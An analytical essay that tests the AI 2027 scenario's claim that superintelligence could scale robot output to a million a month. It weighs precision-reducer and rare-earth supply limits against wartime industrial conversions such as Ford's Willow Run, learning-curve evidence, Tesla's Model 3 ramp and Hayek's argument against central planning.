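Torque sensors measure the force in a joint, encoders measure its position, and roller screws turn a motor's rotation into a strong push or pull. Denain and Rivière suspect that their figures for these parts are too low, because makers publish little about them. But every limit in the table assumes that humanoids get the entire world supply, and makers of industrial arms would still want some of the reducers.

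Supplies of cameras, bearings, wiring, batteries and the motion sensors found in phones would not limit robot production. The world makes 7 billion cameras and 2 billion kilowatt-hours of batteries a year. Even at 5 kilowatt-hours per robot, 12 million robots would use only 3% of the batteries. A company can still run short of something that is plentiful worldwide. In mid-2026, the main limit on Tesla's car production was its capacity to make battery packs.

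The 24-fold increase is an upper figure for AI 2027, because the scenario's million robots a month include vehicles, drones and machine tools. If a tenth of them were humanoids, those humanoids would need 1.2 million sets of reducers a year, about two and a half times current supply, in addition to any the other machines used. Better hands would raise the number of reducers needed. Denain and Rivière say that Optimus has about 50 actuators (powered joints) in each hand, and that a humanoid of that kind might need three times as many reducers as their basic model. Most of the extra reducers would be very small, and existing suppliers might not have the machines to make them in quantity.

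Production of reducers can grow, however. They need accuracy to micrometres, whereas computer chips need nanometres, and they can be made outside a clean room. Chinese firms are already taking business from the established Japanese ones by accepting lower margins and working close to the robot makers. Denain and Rivière expect supply to double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 even without a demand shock, and they think it could grow 10- to 30-fold by 2030 with one. A 24-fold increase is near the top of that range, and they allow three years for it.

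The tables in their report give no limit for magnets, where the difficulty is political. The compact motors in robot joints depend on permanent magnets made with rare earths, and China makes about nine-tenths of the world's supply. In April 2025 China's commerce ministry began requiring licences to export seven rare earths and magnets that contain them. Musk told investors the same month that this had affected Optimus, and that China wanted assurances that the magnets would not be used in weapons. The American zones in AI 2027's race ending exist to build weapons against China, so they could hardly give that assurance. American makers could use motors without rare earths, which are heavier for the same force, or build their own mines and refineries, which normally takes years. A superintelligence might shorten both routes. China's zones would not have this problem, an advantage that AI 2027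 does not discuss.

### Output by the end of 2030

Building the new factories and extra reducers would take most of 2028, so Denain and Rivière count only about two years of fast growth before the end of 2030. They estimate the yearly production rate at that point as follows.

| Type | Clearly achievable | Plausible | At or beyond the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million | over 15 million |
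| Quadrupeds | 2–5 million | 8–15 million | 20 million |
| Drones | 100–200 million | 300–500 million | 1 billion |

AI 2027's output of 12 million robots a year would be just above the plausible range if they were all humanoids, but well within it if they were a mix of humanoids and quadrupeds. So human managers might well reach the scenario's target about two years after its superintelligences do.

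Dividing Denain and Rivière's three years by the multiplier of five guessed in AI 2027 gives a little over seven months. The race ending allows six months, from the middle of 2028 to the end of the year, which implies a multiplier of six. The slowdown ending allows four or five months, which implies about eight. These multipliers are close enough to five that the engineering estimate does not refute AI 2027, but the timeline depends heavily on that guess. If superintelligence only doubled the speed, a build-up that began in February 2028 would reach the same output in August 2029.

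Some people outside the AI 2027 team expect far slower growth. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a participant in a conversation with the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra suggests it would take 10 to 20 years to go from a working prototype to 100 million or a billion cheap, repairable humanoids. That figure is the total number in use, whereas Denain and Rivière estimate yearly output. The two estimates do not necessarily conflict, since the first 100 million robots would take ten years to build at 10 million a year.

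### Whether cars and robots share parts

AI 2027 relies on car plants because it treats robots and cars as similar products. Kokotajlo told the careers charity 80,000 Hours that the two probably use similar types of components and materials. Todd's *How quickly could robots scale up?* compares them by weight. The world builds about 90 million cars a year at 1,500 kilograms each, or 135 billion kilograms. If a robot weighs 80 kilograms and the conversion is 50% efficient, the same industry could produce about 840 million robots a year. Todd rounds this to a billion and thinks it is possible in under five years.

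By this estimate, AI 2027's million robots a month looks modest. A tenth of American car production is 100,000 cars a month, which weigh 150 million kilograms in total. Dividing that by 80 kilograms per robot and halving the result gives about 940,000 robots a month. The first plants OpenBrain converts would then produce nearly the whole million without the rest of the car industry.

Counting precision parts gives a very different answer. Building 840 million humanoids a year with six planetary reducers each would take 5 billion reducers, about 1,700 times what the world makes annually. Most of a car's weight is in its body, glass, seats and wheels, and a plant that makes these well has no particular advantage in making robot joints. In the LessWrong discussion of Todd's *How quickly could robots scale up*, one reader points out that a humanoid has more motors and joints than an entire car.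 Todd accepts that the extra processing might double the difficulty but doubts that this matters in an estimate accurate only to a factor of ten.

Musk agrees with the sceptics on this point, although he has an incentive to persuade investors that robots are easy to make. When Tesla (2026) presented its second-quarter results, he said Optimus would be the hardest product it had ever tried to make in volume, because "everything on the robot is new". Tesla could buy wheels, mirrors and windscreens for its first electric cars from existing suppliers. For Optimus, he said, "there is no supply chain", so Tesla has had to create one or make the parts itself. The lack of suppliers must be partly a result of Tesla's own design, with its elaborate custom hands, since Chinese makers found or made enough parts to ship tens of thousands of simpler humanoids in the first nine months of 2026.

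The same evidence counts against the most pessimistic reply to Todd's essay. The reader who wrote it compares humanoids to surgical robots and chip-making equipment, describes them as hand-built in laboratories, and expects scaling to take 20 years. An average price of about $25,000 is too low for machines of that kind. But the reader's other point, that factories usually stop because they lack materials rather than factory capacity, has held up well. According to Lambert, Tesla's suppliers have been unable to maintain quality at higher volumes, and parts have arrived on the line misaligned.

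Fremont kept mainly the building and the workers from its days as a car plant. Tesla removed the assembly line and moved people over from the Model S, X and Y. A converted plant would also have road and rail links, a power supply, and managers used to scheduling thousands of parts. It would lack lines for assembling joints and hands, equipment for calibrating and testing finished robots, and suppliers able to make reducers, screws and sensors in large numbers. Gearbox factories might be more useful than assembly plants because the car industry already cuts planetary gears by the million for automatic transmissions, although robot joints need gears with much less play.

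### The memory-chip shortage of 2026

Musk also told Tesla's investors that the company would not have enough AI chips to scale up Optimus unless it built its own chip plant. He said the plant would have to make memory as well as processors. Orders from AI data centres have suddenly exceeded what memory factories can make, causing a shortage that has raised the prices of phones and computers.

Existing memory plants have limited capacity, so a buyer who pays more mostly takes memory from other customers. Adding supply takes years. The American memory maker Micron broke ground on a plant in Boise, Idaho, in September 2022, and at the end of 2025 it expected the first wafers in mid-2027. A slump in 2023, when makers had more memory than they could sell, caused part of the delay.

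OpenBrain could also outbid everyone for robot parts, which would help in the first few months. This would help less with reducers than with memory, because the world's entire supply of reducers is enough for only half a million humanoids a year, and outbidding the makers of industrial arms would leave fewer arms for the new factories. But reducer plants are much simpler than memory plants, so the years Micron needed are a poor guide to how long new reducer plants would take to build.

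### Kokotajlo's challenge and the ways around a shortage

Kokotajlo accepts that ordinary obstacles would slow the build-up "enormously", and says this is why it takes a whole year in AI 2027. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he argued that people overcame shortages, regulations and a lack of trained workers in past mobilisations. If superintelligence generally overcomes obstacles faster than people do, he argued, the speed of the build-up should be estimated as a multiple of the historical speed. He would change his mind if someone named a specific bottleneck that even a superintelligence could not relieve. People have suggested lithium and other minerals, but he says none comes close to being such a bottleneck.

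Reducers do not meet the challenge either. They contain no scarce element, ordinary firms know how to make them, and designers can avoid using many of them. A wheeled robot lacks most of the heavily loaded leg joints that need planetary reducers. Larger motors can drive a joint through simpler gears, though this adds weight and uses more energy. In the LessWrong discussion, one contributor describes a "minimum viable" humanoid for factories and building sites that might need plugging in often, work at half speed because of its thick fingers, and wear out within a year. Denain and Rivière likewise think that the highest outputs in their range would probably require stripped-down designs. Making a million crude robots a month would be much easier than making a million copies of Optimus, though robots that last a year would have to be replaced every year.

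Robots could also make the parts. Denain and Rivière expect this to shorten their timetable eventually, but only after the first few waves of production have put enough capable robots to work. Todd agrees that the effect would be small at first, because there are plenty of people to hire, but thinks it would become important once workers were scarce. Another contributor to the same discussion proposes starting with small robots, which work faster because they move shorter distances, and calculates that they could double their number every five weeks. Nobody has built a machine that can copy itself in this way, so the figure shows only what follows from the contributor's assumptions about speed and size.

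Readers of the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, several of whom were responding to AI 2027 by name, doubted the first steps of the build-up more than the later ones. One thought that robots could multiply quickly once they were building each other, but that making the tools to start the process would be very hard even for a superintelligence. Another noted that data centres and chip plants have very long supply chains, and that Second World War bombers were simple by comparison. A third replied that in AI 2027 superintelligences direct all of this work.

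Critics also need to show less than Kokotajlo challenges them to show. Even if everything else took no time, a fivefold speed-up of the whole process would be possible only if the steps that intelligence cannot hurry took no more than a fifth of the original time, or about seven months of Denain and Rivière's three-year estimate. Concrete has to harden, gears have to be heat-treated, cargo has to cross the ocean, and somebody has to run a new joint for long enough to find out when it breaks. Each of these takes days or weeks, and none would be a decisive objection on its own, but the delays add up if the steps have to happen one after another. For example, a supplier might order a grinding machine, wait for it, make trial gears, send them to be tested and then change the design. A superintelligence could run many of these steps in parallel and get more of the designs right the first time.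 Neither Kokotajlo nor his critics have tried to calculate whether it could keep the unavoidable waiting under seven months.

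## Wartime conversion of industry

AI 2027 uses the Second World War as the baseline for its fivefold speed-up. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he and his co-authors looked at how fast economies had changed when political will was strong, then imagined superintelligences managing the change instead of people. He expects that kind of will in 2028 because neither the United States nor China could safely let the other build a robot army alone, and because investors would be eager to pay for the robots anyway.

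### The argument for a factor of five

Kokotajlo argues that ordinary people can convert an economy quickly when they have to, since American car makers were producing planes and tanks within a few years during World War II. He adds that the best industrialists are much faster than the rest, citing Elon Musk, whose rocket company SpaceX has moved several times faster than its rivals. If human ability were close to a natural limit, he argues, the best people would be bunched just below it. Instead they seem to be far ahead of the merely good, who are noticeably ahead of the average, so the limit is probably well above Musk. Kokotajlo reasons that if Musk is twice as fast as other leading industrialists, a superintelligence should be at least twice as fast as Musk, and so at least four times as fast as those industrialists. AI 2027 guesses five. Kokotajlo says there is no actual data behind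 this figure, and a footnote in AI 2027 calls it a reasonable but very uncertain guess that takes bottlenecks into account.

The scenario's example of exceptional speed is Colossus, the data centre that Musk's company xAI built in Memphis. If Huang is right, Musk built it ten times as fast as an ordinary construction manager would have. AI 2027 supposes that its superintelligences are as far above Musk as he is above such managers, which would make them ten times as fast as Musk and a hundred times as fast as the managers. Kokotajlo and colleagues guess a factor of five because they distrust Huang's figure. They are right to distrust it, because Huang's company sells the chips for such data centres and Musk is a large customer.

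A long tail of talent is evidence that the limit lies above Musk, but it doesn't show how far above. SpaceX may owe part of its lead to the weakness of its rivals. The argument may also count the same talent twice. The people who converted American industry in the 1940s included Henry Ford and his production chief, Charles Sorensen, whose company had perfected the moving assembly line. If the wartime record already reflects managers as good as Musk, the multiplier should cover only the step from Musk to a superintelligence. On Kokotajlo's reasoning, that step is a factor of at least two, a minimum well below five.

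### Ford's bomber plant at Willow Run

The American military accepted 6,028 planes in 1940 and 95,272 in 1944, according to the Army Air Forces statistics in *Aircraft and Equipment*. The planes also got bigger, so their total weight rose about 45-fold, according to *The Production Record*, a chapter of the air forces' official history. The history gives most of the credit to new production techniques, but its figures suggest that adding workers and factory space mattered more. The workforce grew perhaps sixteenfold and floor space twelvefold, so output per worker rose only about threefold.

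The car industry's most ambitious contribution was Willow Run, near Detroit, where Ford built the B-24 Liberator, a four-engined bomber. The government at first asked Ford only for parts. Sorensen visited the plane's designer, Consolidated Aircraft, in San Diego and found workers assembling bombers outdoors, where the sun's heat distorted the parts. According to *Willow Run Bomber Plant*, a history by the staff of The Henry Ford, a Michigan museum, Ford then offered to build complete planes on a moving line, and Sorensen boasted that it would finish one an hour.

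Ford built its bombers in a new building more than a mile long, on farmland that Henry Ford owned, rather than in a converted car plant. The company itself switched to war production, along with its managers and methods.

| Date | Progress at Willow Run |
|---|---|
| March or April 1941 | Construction begins |
| September 1941 | First parts |
| End of 1942 | At most 56 complete bombers so far |
| January 1943 | 37 bombers in the month |
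| February 1943 | 70 |
| March 1943 | 96 |
| April 1943 | 146 |
| November 1943 | 1,000th bomber |
| April 1944 | 453 bombers in the month, one every 63 minutes of working time |

The museum dates the start of construction to March 1941, while USO's *Detroit Defied Reality to Help Win World War II* says Ford broke ground on 18 April. The museum counts 56 planes for the whole of 1942, but the Army Air Forces accepted only 24. The peak is also in some doubt, since History of War's *Liberator Production Pool* puts it at 428 planes in August 1944. On any of these figures, Ford had made a few dozen bombers about 20 months after breaking ground, and it took about three years to reach Sorensen's one an hour.

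Output rose twelvefold in the 15 months to April 1944, but only after nearly two years of building, tooling and hiring, during which critics nicknamed the plant "Will it Run". As late as September 1943, Army Air Forces officials suggested that the government take it over. Consolidated, which already knew how to make the plane, delivered 1,123 B-24s from San Diego in 1942. Ford overtook it only in 1944, with 3,991 deliveries against 2,450. If robots follow the same pattern, firms that already make them will supply most of the early growth, and converted car plants will matter more later.

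Design changes caused much of the delay at Willow Run. Ford's methods needed a fixed design, and every change the government ordered meant expensive work on the line. The military eventually let factories keep making standard models and sent the finished planes to separate centres for modification. At their peak, these centres employed more than 45,000 people, more than Willow Run did. Many of the changes were based on what crews had learned in combat, which better planning in Detroit could not have revealed in advance. Robot designers would face a similar problem. AI 2027 supposes that excellent simulations would greatly reduce the need for real-world experience, but not remove it.

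Transporting and housing workers was another problem. The site was 35 miles from Detroit, had no highway or streetcar line, and eventually needed 42,000 people. The government built an expressway, dormitories and thousands of small houses. Kokotajlo expects OpenBrain to pay millions of people to work in the special economic zones, and they would need housing too.

One piece of evidence in the official history, however, helps Kokotajlo's case a good deal. The five leading airframe companies grew from an average of 3,500 employees each at the end of 1938 to over 100,000 at the end of 1943, and they could not find or train managers fast enough. *The Production Record* quotes a study that called the time needed to find and train them "one of the principal factors limiting the speed of the wartime expansion". AI 2027 assumes that a superintelligence could supply management almost without limit.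 Its AIs would also coach new workers through each step, whereas Ford had to put its recruits through classes first.

### Growth before and after other demand shocks

Denain and Rivière compare how fast production grew before and after six wartime shocks. A growth factor of 2.8 means each year's output was 2.8 times the previous year's. The doubling times in the last column follow from their figures.

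| Case | Yearly growth factor before | Yearly growth factor after | Doubling time after |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 8 months |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 6 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 13 months |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1.0 | 4.65 | 5 months |
| First-person-view drones worldwide, Ukraine war | 1.11 | 1.32 | 30 months |
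| US and EU artillery shells, Ukraine war | about 1.0 | 1.7 | 16 months |

They conclude that in the most comparable cases a shock multiplies the growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2. The increase was much larger for rubber and somewhat smaller for drones. These figures are not directly comparable to a fivefold speed-up, because a change in the growth factor differs from a change in doubling time. For fighters, the growth factor was multiplied by 2.2, while the doubling time fell from just over three years to eight months, which is nearly a fivefold acceleration. AI 2027 therefore requires a second acceleration, on top of the first, about as large as the one the war produced.

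The fighter figure may also be generous. In the Army Air Forces statistics, fighter output rose 2.6-fold from 1940 to 1941, then 2.4-fold, 2.2-fold and 1.6-fold over the next three years, an average of about 2.2-fold a year. Some of the slowdown probably reflects weaker demand, because the government was cutting some orders by the autumn of 1944. Rubber has the opposite problem, because growth factors look very large when an industry starts from almost nothing. The United States took four years to build its synthetic rubber industry, even with huge government funding.

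Kokotajlo's more recent example is Ukraine, which he says now makes several million drones a year. He guesses that it made a few hundred at the start of the war. That would be growth of several orders of magnitude in a few years, whereas Denain and Rivière find that worldwide output of first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers by live video, grew by only a third a year. Both could be true, because Ukraine started from very little, in workshops rather than factories, while the world as a whole already had a drone industry and its suppliers. A country can multiply its assembly very quickly when it can buy the parts. It is much less clear that a robot maker could do the same, because it would need to expand the world's supply of reducers.

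He also mentions that the computing power companies use to train AI has grown about threefold a year without a war. That is slightly faster than wartime fighter output grew. However, some of the growth comes from better chips rather than more construction, and AI companies have drawn on a chip industry that already served many other customers.

### Whether mobilisation made factories more productive

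Producing more planes and tanks did not necessarily make American industry more efficient. Two economists have studied this closely, though neither was writing about AI 2027. Field (2023), in *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948*, estimated total factor productivity, which is output relative to the labour and capital used to produce it. If a sector doubles its workers and machines and its output also doubles, its total factor productivity has not changed.

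Field mainly compares 1941 with 1948. American production was more or less on a peacetime footing in both years, which avoids some of the difficulty of comparing cars with bombers. Manufacturing productivity fell by 1.4% a year over the period, leaving it about 9% lower by 1948. He estimates steeper declines during the war itself, of 3.7% a year from 1941 to 1944 and 5.1% a year from 1941 to 1945. Total output still rose substantially because the country used so much more labour and capital (Conversable Economist, *How WWII Reduced US Productivity*, 2023).

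Field attributes the fall mainly to sudden and drastic changes in what factories made. A review on the history site Bunk quotes him as saying that capacity sometimes stood idle because firms were short of materials, parts or workers, or were hoarding them. Japan had also cut off almost all supplies of natural rubber by April 1942, and *The U.S. Rubber Famine during World War II* argues that the shortage reduced both productivity and military strength. Field names the economist Robert Gordon as a continuing sceptic of his case in *The economic consequences of US mobilization for the Second World War*, a reply to a symposium on his book.

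Ilzetzki (2024), of the London School of Economics, found in *Learning by Necessity* that rising demand made aircraft plants more productive. Earlier researchers had shown that plants with more orders or experience were more productive, but the government may have given more orders to plants that were already productive. To separate cause from effect, Ilzetzki digitised archive records for individual production lines and used changes in military strategy, which shifted demand from one type of plane to another for reasons that had little to do with how well a plant was run.

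Ilzetzki measured productivity in planes rather than dollars, so that changing prices would not distort it. In slides from 2021, he put the productivity gain at 0.2% for each 1% increase in demand. Most of the gains came from plants that were already short of capacity, which improved their methods, outsourced work and cut absenteeism. Plants with spare capacity mostly just used more of it.

The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Workers at a bomber plant can learn quickly while a tyre factory elsewhere is short of rubber, and Field's figures cover both. Ilzetzki compares aircraft plants with one another, so his method would not detect a loss that affected all of them equally. The findings suggest that a forced build-up can succeed in the industries a government cares about and still be wasteful overall.

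Field's account is less of a problem for AI 2027's million robots than for its claim that GDP growth is "stratospheric" while factories are converting. A robot economy could avoid part of the loss Field describes, because American factories had to switch to weapons and then back again, whereas the zones would keep making robots. It would still have to make the first switch, which in Field's account caused losses.

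Ilzetzki's result offers some support for the idea that shortages push managers to find better methods. But the effect he measured is too small to account for most of a 60-fold increase in output. If it held at much greater increases in demand than he studied, a 60-fold increase would multiply productivity by about 2.3 (60^0.2), and the factories would still need about 26 times as much labour and capital. Superintelligent managers might find far larger improvements, but those would have to come from their ability rather than from the effect Ilzetzki measured.

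### The dates that follow from the multiplier

Suppose robot output grows like American fighter output, but k times as fast. The time t in years that it needs to grow by a factor M is

t = ln M / (k × ln 2.8)

At five times the wartime speed, output would multiply by 2.8^5, or about 172, in a year. The table gives the time in months for four versions of the target, all ending at a million robots a month.

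| Starting point | Increase needed | Wartime speed | Twice as fast | Five times | Ten times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids, quadrupeds and arms, end of 2027 | 8.6-fold | 25 | 13 | 5 | 3 |
| Industrial arms, 2025 | 20-fold | 35 | 17 | 7 | 3 |
| Humanoids, end of 2027 | 60-fold | 48 | 24 | 10 | 5 |
| Humanoids, 2025 | 750-fold | 77 | 39 | 15 | 8 |

The race ending allows about six months for the build-up, and the slowdown ending allows four or five. If superintelligence multiplies wartime speed by five, the scenario's dates are roughly right for a million robots of mixed types. If the robots are all humanoids, the build-up takes about ten months from the output that Denain and Rivière project for the end of 2027, or fifteen months if the industry is no larger than it was in 2025. With a tenfold speed-up, even the 60-fold increase in the race ending would be achieved on time. If superintelligence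 only doubled the wartime speed, every version would miss its date by at least half a year.

With a multiplier of five, these times are close to the seven months implied by Denain and Rivière's three-year ramp. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because both calculations use the same guess. The choice of precedent matters nearly as much. A 60-fold increase would take under seven months at five times the growth rate of American tank production, fifteen months at five times the Soviet rate, and nearly three years at five times the growth rate of worldwide first-person-view drone production.

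The formula also assumes growth at full speed from the first day. Willow Run made only a few dozen bombers in its first 20 months or so. A fifth of that time is four months. In the slowdown ending, a delay that long would use up most of the available time before the new lines made robots in any quantity. Converting an existing plant should be quicker than building on farmland, as Ford did, but Ford's experience suggests allowing for a slow start.

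### Complexity, compulsion and unavoidable delays

One of Zvi's readers objected that wartime bombers were comparatively simple, but this is not true of their number of parts. Each B-24 contained more than 300,000 rivets in over 500 sizes, while Musk puts Optimus at roughly 10,000 parts. The objection is stronger on precision, since few parts of a bomber had to move as accurately as a finger joint, millions of times, without wearing out. Ford also had a working plane to copy, whereas the factories in AI 2027 make new robots that the AIs designed and nobody has used before.

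War economies had advantages that OpenBrain might lack. The United States began its build-up while still recovering from the Depression, with idle workers and machines, and the government could order firms to stop making other things. Money alone was not enough during 1940 and much of 1941, when many small companies preferred civilian work to weapons contracts, and aircraft makers struggled to find subcontractors until the government cut back car production. After Pearl Harbor, the smaller firms had little choice. Denain and Rivière accept that this power to redirect whole industries makes wartime cases unusual, but they add that demand for capable robots could be a far larger economic shock than any they studied.

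AI 2027 answers some of these objections. People who have lost their jobs to AI provide the spare labour. Factory owners expect such large profits that they compete to work with OpenBrain, which also has government backing. In the slowdown ending, the President uses the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry, to take computing power from rival AI companies. A government willing to do that could presumably also requisition gearboxes. It would still need time to find out which of thousands of suppliers to direct, though a superintelligence might be very good at this.

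The remaining objection is that intelligence does little to shorten some delays, such as curing concrete, shipping and queues for machine tools. The Army Air Forces had to plan far ahead because some items took as long as two years to produce. One of Zvi's readers adds that a country can build faster railways or a fleet of cargo planes, but must rely on its existing transport while it does so. Another reader doubts that even a wartime footing would make a three-year timetable plausible.

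Kokotajlo replies that the wartime figures already include delays like these. This is a good answer to anyone who lowers the historical growth rate to account for shortages, because that would count the shortages twice. But it does not justify dividing the whole period by five, which assumes that waiting time shrinks as much as planning time.

At Willow Run, Ford took about 36 months to go from breaking ground to producing one bomber an hour. Doing this five times as fast would have taken a little over seven months. Ford spent roughly the first five months putting up enough of the building to start making parts. If nobody could have shortened that stage, the other 31 months of work would have had to fit into just over two, about 14 times as fast. If a superintelligence could have halved the building time, it would have needed to do the rest between six and seven times as fast as Ford did.

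## Factory start-ups, learning curves and central planning

A finished factory starts slowly even when it has enough workers and parts. Output rises as staff learn which machines jam, which parts don't fit and which steps they can skip. A superintelligence could shorten this stage a great deal if most problems come from bad planning, but much less if faults show up only when the line runs.

### How cost falls with experience

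In 1936 the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright proposed that the cost of building a given aeroplane in a given plant falls by a steady percentage each time the total number built doubles. Economists call this pattern a learning curve, or Wright's law. If C₁ is the starting cost, x is the factor by which cumulative output has grown, and r is the fall in cost per doubling, the new cost is

C = C₁ × x^(−b), where b = −log₂(1 − r)

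If cost falls 20% with each doubling of cumulative output, the learning-curve exponent b is about 0.32. Makers had built roughly 20,000 humanoids by the end of 2025. Fifteen months' output at a million a month would bring the total to about 15 million, a 750-fold rise. That is about 9.5 doublings, which would cut cost to about 12% of its starting level. A robot that cost $25,000 at the start would then cost about $3,000.

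Experience also lets the same factories make more. If each robot needed 12% as much labour and equipment, the existing workers and machines could make about eight times as many robots. But the industry would still need about 90 times as many workers and machines to raise annual output 750-fold.

The result depends heavily on r. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note on how fast robots could build more robots, collects estimates of how many doublings of output it takes to halve costs in various sectors. The last two columns below follow from those estimates.

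| Sector | Doublings needed to halve cost | Fall per doubling | Cost left after a 750-fold rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 1 to 2.5 | 50% to 24% | 0.1% to 7% |
| Chemicals | 1 to 10 | 50% to 7% | 0.1% to 52% |
| Energy | 2 to 10 | 29% to 7% | 4% to 52% |
| Whole economy | 3 | 21% | 11% |
| Robots | 1 | 50% | 0.1% |

The figure for robots comes from the investment firm ARK Invest, which did not provide its raw data. Over such a long range, the figure would bring a $25,000 robot down to about $33, so it can't hold that far.

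### Learning or new machinery

A learning curve shows cost falling as experience grows, but factors other than learning can produce the same pattern. Much of the evidence comes from Liberty ships, the cargo ships that American yards built in large numbers during the Second World War. In 1965, the economist Leonard Rapping attributed the steep fall in the hours of work per ship to learning. Another economist, Peter Thompson, later re-examined the wartime records and found that the yards had also acquired much more equipment.

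In the first draft of *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, Thompson (1997) concluded that extra equipment, lower quality, new techniques and fuller use of the yard explained virtually all of the rise in output per worker at Calship, one of the largest yards. He measured quality by the chance that a ship would develop fractures serious enough to endanger its crew. In the published article, Thompson (2001) concluded more cautiously that estimates of learning change when the new data on equipment are included, and that the yards gained part of their productivity by lowering quality.

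If Thompson is right, a brilliant manager given the same yard and no new equipment would have achieved much less than the learning curve suggests, because much of the gain came from extra machinery that somebody had to make and install. A robot factory could also have a problem like the fractures, since a plant rushing to raise output can ship weak joints for months before enough of them fail for anyone to notice.

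Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer's *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (2020) used a much wider set of wartime records. In ordinary times output tends to grow exponentially, so experience and time rise together and their effects are hard to separate. Lower prices also bring in more buyers, so it is hard to tell whether higher output lowers costs or lower costs raise output. During the war, demand depended on the fighting, and production of many items rose, levelled off and then fell. Production of Ford's M-20 armoured car, for example, peaked at 400 a month in September 1943 and dropped sharply the next spring, but the hours of work per car continued to fall.

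Lafond and colleagues studied monthly records for 152 ships, aircraft and vehicles, and cost data for more than 500 military products. They attribute about half of the fall in costs to experience and half to a general trend over time, though the results varied widely between products. Mishina's 1999 study of Boeing's B-17 bomber plant in Seattle found that productivity stopped growing when production slowed. That plant is an attractive test because it had one main product, one customer and a short life, but Lafond and colleagues did not find the same pattern in their larger data set.

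The division between experience and time matters for a very fast build-up, because a factory can produce years' worth of output in a few months but would get only a few months of the cost reductions that come with time. Suppose experience and time each account for half of a 20% fall in cost per doubling. A 750-fold rise that took almost no time would then reduce the cost to about 34% of its starting level instead of 12%, and the $25,000 robot would cost about $8,600. This may be too pessimistic, because the trend over time includes inventions and methods from elsewhere in the economy, and superintelligences might speed these up as well.

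An older finding supports AI 2027. In 1945 Allan Searle found that costs fell at rates that differed more between shipyards than between types of ship within a yard. Lafond and colleagues read this as evidence that management matters. If so, bringing every factory up to the standard of the best would produce large gains.

### Tesla's Model 3

Tesla delivered the first 30 Model 3 cars in July 2017. Musk expected to make 20,000 a month by December, and the company told shareholders it would reach 5,000 a week by the end of the year and 10,000 a week sometime in 2018. Tesla's quarterly reports show that output fell short of these targets.

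| Quarter | Target | Model 3s built | Average per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2017 | just over 1,500 cars | 260 | 20 |
| October–December 2017 | 5,000 a week by the end | 2,425 | 190 |
| January–March 2018 | 2,500 a week by the end, after two cuts | 9,766 | 750 |
| April–June 2018 | 5,000 a week by the end | 28,578 | 2,200 |
| July–September 2018 | 50,000 to 55,000 cars | 53,239 | 4,100 |

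Tesla built 2,020 cars in the last week of March 2018 and 5,031 in the last week of June, a rate it had originally planned to reach six months earlier.

The worst early delay was at the battery factory in Nevada, where machines assemble cells into modules. Musk said a subcontractor had failed to make part of the line work, so Tesla had to rewrite the software from scratch and redo much of the machinery. At the car plant in Fremont, Tesla tore out an elaborate network of conveyors that did not work. In April 2018 Musk called the excessive automation his own mistake and wrote, "Humans are underrated." In June the company put up an extra assembly line under a large tent in about three weeks, and workers there did much more by hand.

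One robot kept failing to pick up the fibreglass mats on top of the battery pack. Musk later said in an interview that he had spent a long time trying to speed up this step before asking what the mats were for. The battery safety team told him the mats reduced noise, and the noise team told him they protected against fire. Tesla compared recordings from cars with and without mats, heard no difference, and stopped using them.

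Better planning would have prevented much of this. A copy of a superintelligence assigned to each supplier would probably have noticed the trouble in Nevada months earlier, and it could have rewritten the software in days. It might also have asked both teams about the mats at the start. The failures in handling soft materials would have been harder to prevent this way, because engineers find it hard to predict how a robot will grip a floppy sheet without testing it. Reuters reported in April 2017 that Tesla had also skipped some of the usual trials with temporary tools to start production sooner. Those trials would have revealed faults earlier, but they would also have taken time.

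If planning had removed every delay, Tesla would have met its own schedule and gone from the first deliveries to 5,000 cars a week in about five months instead of eleven. That would have been a little over twice as fast, whereas a fivefold speed-up would have meant reaching 5,000 a week in less than ten weeks. A faster schedule than Musk's may have been possible, but Kokotajlo uses Musk as his example of an exceptionally fast manager, and Musk's schedule allowed almost no time for problems.

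Alexander made a similar argument about avoidable mistakes when he and Kokotajlo discussed AI 2027 with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *2027 Intelligence Explosion*. He said the wartime conversion of car plants was the fastest he knew of, but also "kind of a comedy of errors". He put the possible speed-up from superintelligence at threefold if everything went right, well below the fivefold speed-up in AI 2027's appendix.

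Even Tesla's botched start-up was fast once production began to rise. Output grew about 250-fold between the summer of 2017 and the last week of June 2018, doubling every five or six weeks. Tesla could do this because it had already bought machinery and signed up suppliers for thousands of cars a week, so it was filling existing capacity. Robot makers would not have a similar spare supply of reducers.

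### Hayek's argument against central planners

Inside AI 2027's special economic zones, a single AI decides what every factory makes. The best-known argument against this kind of planning comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek's 1945 essay *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, which addressed proposals to plan national economies.

Hayek granted that finding the best use for resources would be a problem of logic if a planner knew everyone's wants and all the available resources, but no planner ever does. Much of the useful knowledge in an economy concerns what he called "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as an idle machine, a worker whose skill could be put to better use, or a cargo ship about to sail half empty. This knowledge is spread among many people and constantly changes. The statistics that reach a central office leave it out, because compiling them means adding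 together things that differ in ways that matter locally.

Hayek concluded that the people on the spot should make most decisions, and that prices give them what they need to know about everyone else. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises and its users economise, though most don't know whether a mine has closed or somebody has found a new use for it. Each of them can use what they know about their own business to decide how much tin to give up, and nobody has to report that knowledge to a planner.

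Hayek thought that economic problems arise only because of change, which suggests that a fast industrial build-up should be especially hard to plan centrally. In a plant that has made the same gearbox for ten years, a manager can mostly repeat last month's instructions. In a new zone, nobody knows yet which grinding machine drifts out of adjustment on hot afternoons, which foreman can restart a stuck line, or which supplier will deliver on time. Tesla's fibreglass mats are a small example of such missing knowledge within one company, where two teams each believed that the other had a reason for them.

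One reply is that an AI planner could watch people's work in real time through the phones it uses to coach them, as Forethought suggests, and adjust plans for the whole project without having to rely on statistics. Alexander told Patel that Musk speeds up his rocket company by pressing workers about individual parts, but has time for only so many parts. A rocket's supply chain has perhaps 10,000 parts, and a separate copy of a superintelligence could work on each one full time.

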